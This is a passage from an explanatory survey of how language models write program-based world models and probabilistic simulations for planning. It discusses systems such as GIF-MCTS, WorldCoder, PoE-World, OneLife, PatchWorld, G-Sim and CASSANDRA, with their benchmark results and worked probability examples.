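The programs were mostly right for the discrete environments and mostly wrong for the continuous ones. The scoring formula makes the continuous results look better than they are. In five of the twelve continuous environments, the programs that GPT-4 Turbo wrote with GIF-MCTS scored 0.33 or 0.34. A program that predicted only the end signal correctly would get that score, so these programs probably almost never got the next state right. The scores come from models of 2024 and 2025, so they do not show what the strongest models of late 2026 could do.

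Correcting wrong predictions contributed little to accuracy. Dainese and colleagues removed each type of action in turn, using Llama 3. Without *improve*, the action that corrects predictions, accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.85 in the discrete environments and from 0.38 to 0.34 in the continuous ones, which is within the margin of error. Without *fix*, it fell to 0.81 and 0.21. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote programs for the discrete environments, every step on the path to the best program was a *generate* step. The recording was still essential for identifying the best draft, though it served more to select programs than to repair them.

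The speed advantage of code matters more in the continuous environments than for CartPole. The planner samples 1,000 sequences of 100 actions, keeps the best 100, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats this for 20 rounds. One plan therefore requires two million simulated steps. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, a step took 0.0001 seconds in code and 6.1 seconds when GPT-4 Turbo predicted it directly. At those speeds, a plan takes a little over three minutes with code and about 141 days with the language model. None of GPT-4 Turbo's direct predictions in this timing test was accurate.

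### Why a mostly correct program can be useless for planning

With GPT-4.1-mini in the discrete environments, WorldCoder, GIF-MCTS and Agent2World all had accuracies between 0.90 and 0.92, but their returns ranged from 0.54 to 0.83. Accuracy weights all predictions equally, while a planner depends much more on some than on others.

Dainese and colleagues found that the programs often missed the end of the task. Suppose an episode has 50 steps, and only the last one brings a reward. A program that predicts every state correctly but never predicts a reward or an end makes two errors in 150 predictions, an accuracy of 98.7%. But no plan earns a reward in this program, so the planner has no basis for choosing between actions. Successful endings are also rare in the recordings, so the language model has few examples of them.

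The problem was especially clear in a simplified version of the game Read to Fight Monsters. The player faces two monsters from different teams and finds two items, each of which works against one of the monsters. To win, the player must work out from a manual which monster to fight and which item to use. With ten calls to GPT-4 Turbo, GIF-MCTS wrote a program with an accuracy of 0.71, but the planner's return was only 0.31. With 50 calls, accuracy and return were both 1.00. For WorldCoder, using 50 calls instead of ten raised the program's accuracy from 0.33 to 0.64, but the return fell from 0.22 to −0.06. Each return is an average over only ten episodes, so this drop may be chance, but there is no sign that the extra accuracy helped.

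A program can also be useful despite low accuracy. For Reacher, a robot arm that has to touch a target, GPT-4 Turbo's program had an accuracy of 0.42 and a return of 0.88. A planner only has to rank actions, and a program can rank them well even if its predictions are slightly wrong.

Sometimes the planner fails even when the generated program is accurate. In MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, GPT-4 Turbo's program predicted every recorded step correctly, but the planner never reached the top, even with the true environment as its world model. Because the planner did no better than random actions with the true environment, the normalized return is undefined. The same happened in Acrobot, so the returns that Dainese and colleagues report for environments with discrete actions are averages over four environments.

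*Code to Control* (2026) provides further evidence that planners can be the bottleneck. A language model writes a controller, which is a program that chooses actions directly, without a world model. The controllers beat planning with GIF-MCTS and WorldCoder programs in nine of ten continuous environments. In six of the ten, they also beat the planner that Dainese and colleagues had given the true simulator, so even a perfect world model would not have closed the gap. Tang and colleagues point out that a controller serves only one goal, while a planner can use the same world model for many.

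### What a perfect replay does not prove

A program that predicts every recorded step correctly may still be wrong about situations outside the recording. In the extreme case, a program could reach 100% accuracy on the recorded steps by storing them in a table and looking up each answer, without containing any of the world's rules.

A written description can supply rules that the recording lacks. Dainese and colleagues repeated the monster game experiment with a recording of ten defeats, so GPT-4 never received an example of the reward for winning. Its program still predicted that reward correctly on test recordings that included wins, because the manual gave the rule.

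A rule missing from both the description and the recording can go unnoticed. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Javier Aguilar Martín added a rule to a small chess-like game: if neither side has won after 100 moves, the one with more pieces wins. The rule decides only 2.5% of games between random players, but about half of the games between capable ones. If a rule affects a share r of random games, a recording of N such games misses it with probability

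(1 − r)ᴺ

For r = 0.025 and N = 40, this is about 36%. It takes about 180 games to bring the probability below 1%.

Aguilar Martín then measured how much the missing rule matters in play. A planner whose program lacked the rule scored 40.4% against an opponent that knew it, counting draws as half a win. When both players knew the rule, the planner scored 49.5%. These figures come from a hand-written program, which isolates the effect of the rule. Language models also wrote 20 programs from the incomplete rules, and the nine that passed the replay test scored 34.5% on average.

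More data did not solve the problem. GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini each left the rule out in all 20 attempts, even with recordings of 200 games that almost certainly included the rule in action. Aguilar Martín also gave them 54 examples in which the rule applied and up to 12 rounds of revision. The replay test now detected an error, but neither model found the rule. When the written description included the rule, GPT-5.4 mini coded it correctly on the first attempt.

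This seems to conflict with the results from ALFWorld, where GPT-4 corrected its program after the agent failed to take something from a closed container. The results probably differ because everyone knows closed containers have to be opened, whereas Aguilar Martín had made up the tie-break. A wrong prediction may be most useful when the language model learned the missing rule in training but left it out of the program. If so, replaying observations works well for completing a simulation of a familiar process but poorly for discovering how an unfamiliar one works.

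In a very small world, a test can cover every reachable state. Aguilar Martín checked a generated tic-tac-toe program on all 5,478 and found no error that could affect play. In larger worlds, it helps to test situations that a planner reaches, since random play may never reach them. Replaying games between capable players exposed the missing tie-break. WorldCoder gets such tests automatically, because most of its data come from carrying out its own plans. But it stops checking for errors once its plans succeed, so it may never correct a wrong rule that its current goal does not involve.

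These replay tests assume that each pair of state and action has one correct result and that the recording contains the full state. If the result also depends on chance or hidden facts, a mismatch does not prove that the program is wrong.

### Testing one abstract action at a time

A list of mismatched coordinates may not help a language model much in deciding which rule to change. In *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025) address this with TheoryCoder, a system that describes the world at two levels. People write the upper level, a set of general actions such as "move to" and "push to", in PDDL. GPT-4o writes the lower level, a Python program that predicts what each key press does.

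Planning also happens at both levels. A PDDL planner first finds a sequence of abstract actions, and a search through the Python program then finds the key presses for each action. With four options for each key press, there are about a trillion possible sequences of twenty key presses, while four separate searches of five key presses each cover only 4 × 4⁵ = 4,096 sequences. The actual saving is smaller because many sequences lead to the same state, and the researchers found no significant difference in planning time in the smallest games.

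The abstract actions also help with corrections. *Baba Is You* is a puzzle game in which the player pushes words around to change the rules. If the player forms the sentence "rock is flag", every rock turns into a flag. GPT-4o's program did not include this effect, so it predicted a rock where a flag appeared. TheoryCoder returned the predicted and observed states to GPT-4o and added that the agent had just carried out the abstract action of forming the rule "rock is flag". This label indicates which part of the program needs changing.

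When a plan fails even though every prediction was correct, or when the planner finds no plan, TheoryCoder tries other abstract actions whose preconditions hold. In one case it pushed a rock into a patch of goop, and both disappeared, although the program had predicted that they would occupy the same square. In the same situation, WorldCoder would ask GPT-4 to imagine a route to the goal. TheoryCoder instead works through a list of possible experiments, so it can discover effects that nobody would have guessed, but it can only try actions that people have defined.

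Ahmed and colleagues compared TheoryCoder with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, which planned the moves itself. Each system could call its language model up to six times per level, and o1 received the results of its failed plans. TheoryCoder solved a larger share of the levels with fewer calls. The comparison somewhat favours TheoryCoder, because people had supplied it with suitable concepts for each game. A follow-up study, *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026), therefore addresses learning the abstract actions as well.

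## How can a program represent chance, hidden state and unknown constants?

Suppose someone buys fresh milk every morning, and on one day in ten it is sour by evening. The kitchen program, in which milk always stays fresh, returns exactly one next state, so it gives that state a probability of 1 and every other state 0. The probability of a recording is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If a recording covers ten days and the milk turns sour on one of them, the program gives it a probability of 0, even though it predicted the other nine days correctly. A program in which milk turns sour with probability 0.1 gives the same recording a probability of 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.04.

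There may be no rule that makes the milk turn sour on exactly that day, though a language model repairing the first program may look for one. The milk may spoil at random. Someone may have left it out of the fridge, which the recording does not show. Or milk may always spoil after a certain number of hours, and the program has the wrong number. Chance, hidden facts and unknown constants can all produce the same mismatch, but each requires a different change to the program.

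### Many small rules

If a world model consists of many short programs, an error in one doesn't necessarily ruin the rest. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to write hundreds of such programs for the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Each program is a rule about one property of one type of object. For example, a rule might set the player's vertical speed when the player touches a ladder.

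The system combines the rules by multiplying their predictions. If h is the history of the game so far, o' the next observation, pᵢ the prediction of rule i and θᵢ the weight of that rule, then

p(o' | h) ∝ ∏ pᵢ(o' | h)^θᵢ

where ∝ means that the system rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose one rule gives positions 4 and 5 the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, another gives them 0.05 and 0.95, and both weights are 1. The products are 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19. Dividing each by their sum, 0.23, gives 0.17 and 0.83. The second rule has more influence because it is more certain. With a weight of 2 for the first rule, its probabilities count squared, and the result is 0.46 and 0.54. A weight of 0 removes a rule altogether.

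A rule that does not mention a property gives all its values the same probability. The rule therefore multiplies every option by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled, so a rule about skulls doesn't affect a prediction about ladders.

GPT-4o writes the rules as ordinary Python functions that set a property to a value. The system turns each function into a probability distribution that peaks at that value and gives every other value a little probability. Otherwise, one wrong rule could reduce the probability of the true outcome to zero. Piriyakulkij and colleagues found this approach much more effective than asking for probabilities directly, presumably because language models were trained on far more ordinary Python.

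GPT-4o produces the rules by reading a short stretch of play, listing possible reasons for each change, and writing a function for each reason. Many of the reasons are wrong, so an optimizer chooses the rule weights that make the recorded play most probable, and the system deletes every rule with a weight below 0.01. The process repeats as the agent records more play.

The rules can also read earlier frames, which helps with facts missing from the current frame, such as how long the player has been falling. The researchers chose this over adding hidden variables to the state, because every new variable would change the input of all the other rules.

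In the experiments, the system started from a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames for each game. The researchers also built a version of Pong with three balls and three opponents, and a version of Montezuma's Revenge with ladders and enemies arranged differently, for which there were no demonstrations. In the table, the Pong scores are the player's points minus the opponents' points. A score of 100 in Montezuma's Revenge means the agent collected a key.

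| Agent | Pong | Pong, three balls | Montezuma's Revenge | Montezuma's Revenge, rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder's program with the same planner | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World with planner | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World still clearly lost at Pong, and PPO (the standard reinforcement-learning method) overtook it after more than a million steps. But it was the only method to reach the key in Montezuma's Revenge. Its program for that game was more than 4,000 lines long and captured how platforms and ladders limit the player's movement. WorldCoder's single program had fewer than 100 lines, let the player fly around the map and included bullets that the game doesn't have.

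The system was less reliable than its scores of 100 suggest. The planner reached the key in five of nine attempts in the original game and four of nine in the rearranged one. These attempts used *hard constraints*, which are functions that exclude impossible scenes, such as a player hanging beside a rope instead of on it. Without them, the planner succeeded in two of nine attempts in each version. Removing the constraints hardly changed the share of next observations that the rules predicted correctly, which was about 0.3 in the original game and 0.43 in the rearranged one.

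PoE-World needs a reliable list of the objects on the screen, with their positions and speeds. Existing software extracts these lists from Atari games, but the researchers had to correct it by hand for each game, so they tested only two.

### Rules with preconditions

Random events are more common in Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights zombies. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) uses Crafter to test OneLife, a system that learns from a single run with no goal and no reward. A random player would die too soon to see much of the game, so a language model explores it instead. The model has general knowledge of the enemies and materials in such games, but not of Crafter's specific rules.

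After the run, a language model writes a rule for each change in the recorded state. Every rule has a precondition and an effect. Here is one of the generated rules in simplified form:

```python
def precondition(state, action):
    return (action == "do" and state.facing == "stone"
            and state.player.has_pickaxe)

def effect(state):
    state.player.stone += 1
    state.facing = "grass"
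```

An effect can also list several possible values. One rule lets a skeleton's horizontal and vertical positions each stay the same or change by one in either direction. Another rule predicts that skeletons stand still. The system multiplies the predictions as PoE-World does, but includes only rules whose preconditions hold and that mention the property being predicted. When it fits the weights, each observed change affects only the weights of those rules, so a zombie's movement does not affect the weight of the rule for mining stone.

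Because the game is random, Khan and colleagues did not simply count correct predictions. They took the true next state and added false ones, in which, for example, a zombie teleports or the player receives the wrong tool. Each test had between 7 and 11 candidates, which the world model ranked by probability. The *mean reciprocal rank* over N tests is

MRR = (1/N) Σ 1/rᵢ

where rᵢ is the rank of the true state in test i. It is 1 if the true state always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The edit distance in the table is the number of changes needed to turn a generated state into the true one.

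| World model | True state ranked first | MRR | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.5% | 0.322 | 121.5 |
| WorldCoder | 0.0% | 0.264 | 27.2 |
| OneLife's rules, PoE-World's weighting | 10.8% | 0.351 | 10.6 |
| OneLife without fitted weights | 13.0% | 0.429 | 8.5 |
| OneLife | 18.7% | 0.479 | 8.8 |

WorldCoder's deterministic program never ranked the true state first. OneLife ranked it first in fewer than one in five tests, although it beat PoE-World's weighting in 16 of 23 types of situation. OneLife's rules had a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 0.429 without fitted weights, so the fitting accounts for less than half of its MRR lead over PoE-World's weighting.

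The researchers also simulated two plans in each of three situations. OneLife's world model identified the better plan every time, though guessing would do so one time in eight. For collecting stone and making swords, the simulated rewards matched the true ones exactly. For fighting zombies, the true rewards were 2.0 for making a sword first and 1.0 for attacking immediately, but the simulated rewards were 2.03 and 1.67, so the model greatly underestimated the advantage of the sword.

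OneLife handles chance but not hidden state. Khan and colleagues rebuilt Crafter to expose its complete state as structured text, including every zombie's health and the player's hunger and fatigue.

PoE-World and OneLife also assume that, given what has happened so far, each property changes independently of the others. This can produce impossible combinations. If the skeleton rule gives its three horizontal and three vertical options equal probability, both coordinates change in four cases out of nine, which would never happen with a skeleton that moves along only one axis at a time. When a player pushes a box, either both move or neither does, but independent rules can move the player into the box.

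*OPINE-World* (2026) found evidence of this difficulty in the games of ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well agents learn unfamiliar rules. Given the same recorded exploration, programs that could link different types of objects predicted new steps best on average. Programs organized by object type were longer and less accurate. Most successful programs combined a central transition function with small helper functions for objects. Dividing a world into small rules therefore works best where its mechanisms are separate.

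### Hidden state

If a drawer is closed, a description of the room does not include its contents, and nobody can check a program's guess about them until someone opens the drawer. *PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in text environments, where the language model that writes the program receives only actions and the text that follows them, never the true state.

The program keeps a *belief*, its own record of what the state might be. In the word-guessing game Wordle, the belief can be the set of words that are still possible. Given a belief b and an action a, the program makes a prediction in two steps:

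b̃ = f(b, a)

ô = ρ(b̃, a)

The function f updates the belief, and ρ turns the new belief into text. When the real text o' arrives, a third function, g, corrects the belief:

b' = g(b̃, o')

Suppose the program's belief is that the milk is in the closed fridge. After "open fridge", the program predicts a text that mentions milk, but the real text describes an empty fridge. The function g then updates the belief by removing the milk from the fridge and marking its location as unknown, so the next prediction starts from the corrected belief.

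Here a wrong prediction does not show that f is faulty, because no program could have predicted that the fridge was empty. A language model can still remove the mismatch by hard-coding this fridge as empty. The program will then fit the recording but make wrong predictions in kitchens where the fridge has food in it.

PatchWorld guards against this by using separate recordings for writing and checking. It selects up to 60 examples from the first set, including both successes and failures of each type of action, such as taking an object from an open cupboard and from a closed one, and the language model writes a program from them. The system then replays the second set and gives the model up to 16 of the most serious errors and a summary of what they have in common. The model proposes several revisions, and the system accepts one only if it lowers the error score over the whole second set.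 *Mind-Studio* also uses held-out recordings to choose among candidate programs for partially observable games.

The researchers tested the result in seven environments, including ALFWorld, WebShop and Wordle. Before each move, a language model proposed several actions, a world model predicted the text that would follow each, and the language model chose one of the actions. The table shows the average share of tasks completed and a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the predicted wording matched the real text.

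| Source of the predictions | Word match | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None (ReAct) | – | 74.4% |
| Language model | 0.64 | 75.7% |
| Fine-tuned small language model | 0.85 | 63.5% |
| WorldCoder | 0.63 | 64.4% |
| PoE-World | 0.63 | 69.3% |
| PatchWorld | 0.57 | 76.4% |
| PatchWorld with stored texts | 0.69 | 72.9% |

PatchWorld's programs did as well as predictions by the language model and saved about 64,000 tokens per task. Writing each program took 17 to 28 language model calls on average. The advantage over an agent with no world model is less certain, because it comes entirely from the maze environment, where success rose from 83% to 100%. Every score there is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests very few test mazes. In the other six environments, the agent without a world model did slightly better on average. In ALFWorld, the agent succeeded 17.5% of the time without a world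 model and 6% with PatchWorld.

The predictions with the closest wording did not lead to the best decisions. The version in the last row of the table stores texts from the training recordings and reuses them when the same observation and action recur. This brought the predictions closer to the actual text but reduced the number of completed tasks. Matching the name of every object in a room raises the word score, but an agent mainly needs to know whether an action will work.

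PatchWorld needs recordings that reveal enough about the hidden facts over time. Its belief is deterministic, so it can't represent a 0.7 probability that the milk is in the fridge. Bai and colleagues leave modelling chance to future work. For card games, Lehrach and colleagues' main method uses recordings that reveal the hidden cards afterwards, which they note can be unrealistic.

### Structure from the language model, numbers from data

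In all the systems described so far, the language model writes the constants as well as the rules. *VisualPatchWorld* separates the two tasks, and its two-link robot arm shows why this matters. If ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the lengths of the links, α is the angle of the shoulder and β the angle of the elbow, the position of the fingertip is

x = ℓ₁ cos α + ℓ₂ cos(α + β)

y = ℓ₁ sin α + ℓ₂ sin(α + β)

Six earlier methods, including WorldCoder, PoE-World and PatchWorld, missed this relation. They treated the fingertip as a free point, for instance by adding a multiple of the action to x. A small turn of the shoulder moves the fingertip of a straight arm up if the arm points to the right, but to the left if the arm points up. Averaged over all directions, the effect is zero. When the researchers fitted the constants of a free-point program, the multiple shrank almost to zero and the predicted fingertip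 stopped moving.

In VisualPatchWorld, the language model writes six programs in a single call, and they must differ in their mechanisms and not just in their numbers. Each may have up to 12 named constants. A numerical optimizer then chooses the constants θ that minimize

Σ ‖(ŝ − s) / σ‖²

where s is a recorded state, ŝ the program's prediction for it up to five steps ahead, and σ the typical change of each variable in one step. Dividing by σ prevents variables with large numbers from dominating the sum. The system keeps the program with the smallest error on recordings that the optimizer has not used.

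Every run with Qwen3.5 produced a program with the correct equations for the fingertip. In one run, the model set both link lengths to 1.0, and the optimizer brought them to within 3% of the true 0.12 metres. Qwen3-Coder never proposed these equations, and fitting the constants could not supply them. The researchers then had each language model write a general list of 24 mechanisms from mechanics and robotics before giving it any of the tasks. With its own list in the prompt, Qwen3-Coder proposed the right equations for the arm, and its success rate rose from 16% to 84%. It could already describe the necessary mechanisms but did not apply them when given only the recorded numbers.

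The second task, PushT, requires pushing a T-shaped block into a given position. A single call to Qwen3.5 gave an average success rate of 12.8% over three runs. The first programs for contact treated the block as a circle and rotated it around the wrong point.

Four rounds of revision raised the success rate to 92.3%, compared with 96.8% for a planner that used the true simulator. The language model first wrote general collision code and corrected it on artificial scenes until it passed nine tests, such as checking that objects don't overlap and that a push turns a body in the right direction. Another part of the system reconstructed the T shape from the boundary between places where the pusher had moved the block and places where it had not. It also worked out how the pusher responds to commands. The success rate was 53.1% with code that passed only seven of the nine tests, 83.1% with code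 that passed all nine, and 92.3% with the pusher's response added.

These figures are for Qwen3.5. Revision raised the success rate on PushT to only 51% with Qwen3-Coder and 60% with gpt-oss-120b, and neither model's collision code passed all nine tests. The main results also use exact positions from the simulator. When the system worked only from camera images, Qwen3.5 reached 75.6% on PushT.

Better optimization cannot recover a constant if the data don't contain the event it describes. In another task, a point moves between two rooms, and only 21 of 892 recorded steps touch the wall. The language model's wall-collision code passed its tests, but the fitted wall was still in the wrong place. Recordings of the arm seldom reach the angle where its elbow stops bending. Adding this limit hardly changed the prediction error, but without it the planner tried to move the arm to impossible positions,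 and success in one run fell to 83%.

Least-squares fitting suits a smooth, deterministic mechanism. It is less suitable for a hospital simulation in which patients arrive at random and beds come in whole numbers, because a small change in a constant may have no effect or may suddenly fill the last bed. *G-Sim* (Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses calibration methods that only run the simulation and compare its results with the data. The language model proposes the simulation's parts and how they connect. After each calibration, it receives a description of the remaining errors, such as too many patients at weekends, and can change the structure.

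G-Sim offers two ways to estimate the unknown constants. An evolutionary search tries many sets of values and continues from those that best fit the data. Simulation-based inference runs the simulation with many sets of values and trains a neural network to infer the values from the results. This method produces a probability distribution over the values, which shows how precisely the data determine them.

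The table gives the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and true outcomes on three tasks. This distance reflects how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other, so lower is better.

| Method | Epidemic | Supply chain | Hospital beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on the data | 3.30 | 2.29 | 199 |
| First program, not calibrated | 1.17 | 2.63 | 102 |
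| G-Sim, evolutionary search | 0.41 | 1.55 | 101 |
| G-Sim, simulation-based inference | 0.35 | 1.22 | 5.24 |

For the epidemic, calibration and revision reduced the error by about two thirds. For the supply chain, the results varied so much between runs that the differences may be due to chance. For the hospital, evolutionary search barely reduced the error, while simulation-based inference reduced it by a factor of about 19. Each run also searched for its own structure, so the calibration method may not explain the whole difference.

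An explicit structure lets a user change one part of the simulation. In a simple epidemic model, the expected number of new infections is βSI/N, where S is the number of people who can still catch the disease, I the number infected, N the population and β the infection rate. A user can simulate a lockdown by multiplying β by a number below 1. G-Sim's program followed the true course of the epidemic under lockdowns that were not in the training data. When the researchers used it to choose how many hospital beds to add and when to start a 20-day lockdown, they got 2,500 beds and day 15, while the best choice was 2,500 beds and day 10.

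All the data came from simulators that the researchers had written, so a compact program was certain to exist. There may not be one for data from a real hospital. Holt and colleagues also point out that the probability distribution over the constants is calculated on the assumption that the program's structure is correct. If a disease has an incubation period and the program doesn't include it, fitting the program to plenty of data may give a very precise but wrong infection rate.

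### Random quantities that depend on each other

When a business buys a pizza oven, the price is fixed but the effect on customers varies. *CASSANDRA* (Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan et al., 2026) uses code for effects that are certain, such as the price, and a *Bayesian network* for those that are random. A Bayesian network is a graph with arrows from each variable to those that depend on it, and no loops. To simulate a day, the system draws each variable after the ones it depends on. It might draw customer satisfaction, then the number of customers given that satisfaction, then sales given the number of customers. If it drew them independently, it could produce a day with high sales but no customers.

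A language model proposes the first graphs from a description of the business. A search then adds, removes and changes arrows. It favours graphs that fit the recorded data and have few arrows, and for which the language model assigns a high probability to "yes" when asked whether the arrows match the description. Small neural networks learn the distribution of each variable from the data.

In a simulated coffee shop, the search found that satisfied customers bring in more customers on the same day, which the description did not mention. It also added a false connection between coffee and milk stocks. An agent that planned with this network had an average budget of 9,951 after 50 days. The average was 4,853 with independent random variables, and some of those runs ended in bankruptcy. It was 1,670 when the search started from a random graph and did not use the language model.

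Yet the three versions predicted the next day about equally well. For the budget, the typical error was 129 with the full system, 126 with independent variables and 127 without the language model's guidance.

A larger test used a simulated theme park, where an agent builds rides, sets prices and hires staff. About 95% of the agents that planned with CASSANDRA avoided bankruptcy for 50 days, compared with 29% of those that used independent random variables. The figure was 27% for WALL-E, which uses a language model to predict the next state and generated code to check whether actions are possible. WALL-E was so slow that its planner could run only two rounds of search per decision, while CASSANDRA's ran 90, so the difference in results reflects speed as well as accuracy.

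CASSANDRA needs a written description of the business and recordings of reasonably good play. For the theme park, the recordings came from an agent that planned with the true simulator. Someone also has to decide in advance which variables are deterministic and which are random. Lymperopoulos and colleagues consider this choice natural in many realistic settings. It is natural for the price of an oven but harder for the sour milk, because the recording alone does not show whether chance or a forgotten bottle was responsible.

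## Does writing a simulation first lead to better answers?

When milk turns sour, a program can calculate how likely it is that somebody left the bottle out of the fridge. Suppose people leave it out on 5% of days, and the milk turns sour 80% of the time when they do and 6% when they don't. In 1,000 simulated days, the bottle is left out on about 50, and the milk turns sour on about 40 of those. It also turns sour on about 57 of the other 950 days. The bottle was therefore left out on about 40 of the 97 days with sour milk, or 41%.

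Some cognitive scientists think people answer many everyday questions by building a small mental model of the situation and running it. A language model could do the same with code by writing a short program about the situation, running it and reading off the answer. The program needs to answer only one question, so it can leave out anything irrelevant to that question.

### Priors, observations and queries

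The milk calculation is a simple probabilistic program with three parts. Each unknown quantity has a *prior distribution*, which gives the probability of each possible value before any evidence. An observation, or *condition*, rules out the simulated cases that contradict it. A *query* returns the quantity of interest from the remaining cases, and the resulting probabilities form the *posterior distribution*.

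Tug-of-war is a standard example in cognitive science because a player's strength can't be seen directly. In the version below, Ana and Ben each have a strength of 40 or 60, with equal probability. In one match out of five, a player is lazy and pulls at half strength. The harder pull wins, and a coin toss decides ties.

```python
from random import choice, random

def simulate():
    ana, ben = choice([40, 60]), choice([40, 60])    # weak or strong
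    pull_a = ana / 2 if random() < 0.2 else ana      # sometimes lazy
    pull_b = ben / 2 if random() < 0.2 else ben
    ana_wins = pull_a > pull_b or (pull_a == pull_b and random() < 0.5)
    return ana, ana_wins

runs = [simulate() for _ in range(10_000)]
kept = [ana for ana, ana_wins in runs if ana_wins]   # condition: Ana won
print(kept.count(60) / len(kept))                    # query: is Ana strong?
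```

The program prints a number close to 0.67. In this small case it is possible to check the result by hand. A strong player beats a weak one whenever the strong player makes an effort (0.8) and also when both are lazy (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so in 84% of matches. Two equal players each win half the time. A strong Ana therefore wins with probability ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.84 = 0.67, and a weak Ana with probability ½ × 0.16 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.33. Bayes' rule gives

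P(strong | win) = (0.5 × 0.67) / (0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.33) = 0.67

Other queries can use the same model. The probability that Ana would beat Ben in a rematch is about 62%. If we learn that Ben was lazy in the first match, the probability that Ana is strong falls from 67% to 53%, because his laziness already explains most of the win. This drop follows from how strength and effort produce a result in the model, so it needs no separate rule for discounting wins against lazy opponents.

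Discarding the runs that contradict the evidence is called rejection sampling. It is simple but wasteful. If the observations together have a one-in-a-million probability, getting a thousand usable runs takes about a billion attempts. Rejection sampling also fails for precise measurements, because almost no run will match them exactly. For these, a program can instead keep every run and weight it by how probable the measurement would be given that run.

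### From physics questions to uncertain ones

*Mind's Eye* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to simulate before answering, using an ordinary physics engine, MuJoCo. A small language model turned each question, such as which of two baseballs of different weights lands first, into a scene for the engine to simulate. A script then described the outcome in words, for example that both balls take the same time to fall, and added this hint to the question before the main language model answered.

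The test covered 39 types of question about topics such as friction, collisions and slopes, and all of them asked for comparisons, so no model could succeed by putting numbers into a formula. With five worked examples, GPT-3 answered 38.2% correctly on its own, not much better than guessing among "greater", "smaller" and "the same". With the hints, it answered 84.2% correctly.

However, the hint came close to stating the answer. Liu and colleagues had also trained the small model on 200,000 examples made from templates for the same 39 types of question. The experiment shows that GPT-3 could use the result of a correct simulation, but it provides little evidence about whether a language model can write one for an unfamiliar question.

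A physics engine also needs a complete scene, but ordinary descriptions leave out many details. *From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) proposed using probabilistic programs to handle the missing details. Its language model, Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, is used only to translate each statement into a condition and each question into a query in Church, a probabilistic programming language. Church then does the inference.

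Their tug-of-war program draws each player's strength from a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 20, and gives each player a tendency to be lazy. A friend reports that Josh beat Lio, then Alex, and then both of them together. From 1,000 simulated cases consistent with these results, Church estimates that Josh's strength is a little less than one standard deviation above average, and that a newcomer, Gabe, has a 23.9% chance of beating him. If Gabe then wins and Josh is rarely lazy, Gabe is probably strong, but if Josh is often lazy, Gabe may just have been lucky.

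Codex also had to turn vague words into numbers. It translated "pretty strong" as a strength above 60, and "real slackers" as a laziness above 0.9. These thresholds are reasonable but arbitrary, and the inference that follows uses them as if they were exact.

The paper applies the same method to three other kinds of reasoning:

- Relational reasoning uses a program that generates random family trees. Suppose Charlie has two known children, Avery and Blake, and a grandchild, Dana. Hearing that Blake has two children makes Blake the likelier parent, but hearing that Dana is an only child rules Blake out.
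- Physical reasoning connects descriptions of objects on a table to a graphics program and a physics simulator.
- Social reasoning uses a planning algorithm to infer what people want from what they do.

Wong and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, and people had written the world model in advance for most of them. Later in the paper, the language model also adds new concepts and writes new world models from descriptions.

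Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2023) tested the physical version numerically in *Grounded physical language understanding with probabilistic programs and simulated worlds*. They described 64 arrangements of red and yellow blocks on a table, such as one tall yellow stack on the left edge and no red blocks on the right edge. About 40 people rated each case from 1 (definitely red) to 7 (definitely yellow), judging which color would have more blocks land on the floor if something bumped the table hard enough to knock blocks off.

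Codex translated each description into conditions on a program that generates random tables of blocks. A physics engine simulated the bump on ten tables that met the conditions, and the share of outcomes with more yellow blocks became a rating. For comparison, Codex rated the cases directly, with and without ten examples of human answers. The results table gives R², the share of the variation in people's average ratings that each method explains.

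| Descriptions | Program and physics engine | Codex directly | Codex directly, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Easy (one kind of concept) | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Moderate (two kinds) | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Challenging (three or four kinds) | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The program's advantage grew as the descriptions became more complex. Each added phrase, such as "near the yellow stack" or "most of the stacks", adds one condition to the program, and sampling combines the conditions. Codex had to combine them in a single direct answer and largely failed on the hardest descriptions.

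Direct answers were better in cases that people can settle exactly. When half the blocks were red and half yellow, people chose the middle of the scale, while the results of ten random simulations scattered around it. People also assumed that a speaker would mention the edge of the table only if it mattered, but the program used only the literal meaning of each sentence.

### Building the model on demand

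Zhang and colleagues wrote the block world themselves, including a definition of "tall". Someone who asks about an unfamiliar situation has no such program to start from. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a *model synthesis architecture* in which a language model writes the whole program for each new situation.

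Ideally, an answer A to a problem τ would take into account everything the reasoner knows, K. That is far too much to compute with, so the system replaces it with a small model M that contains only what seems relevant:

P(A | τ, K) ≈ P(A | M)

The language model, Llama 3.1 70B, builds M in stages. Take a tug-of-war in which Kay pulls a shoulder muscle in the first match.

1. The language model translates the observations and questions into code. "Kay pulled a muscle in the first match" becomes a condition that calls a function for pulled muscles, although no such function exists yet.
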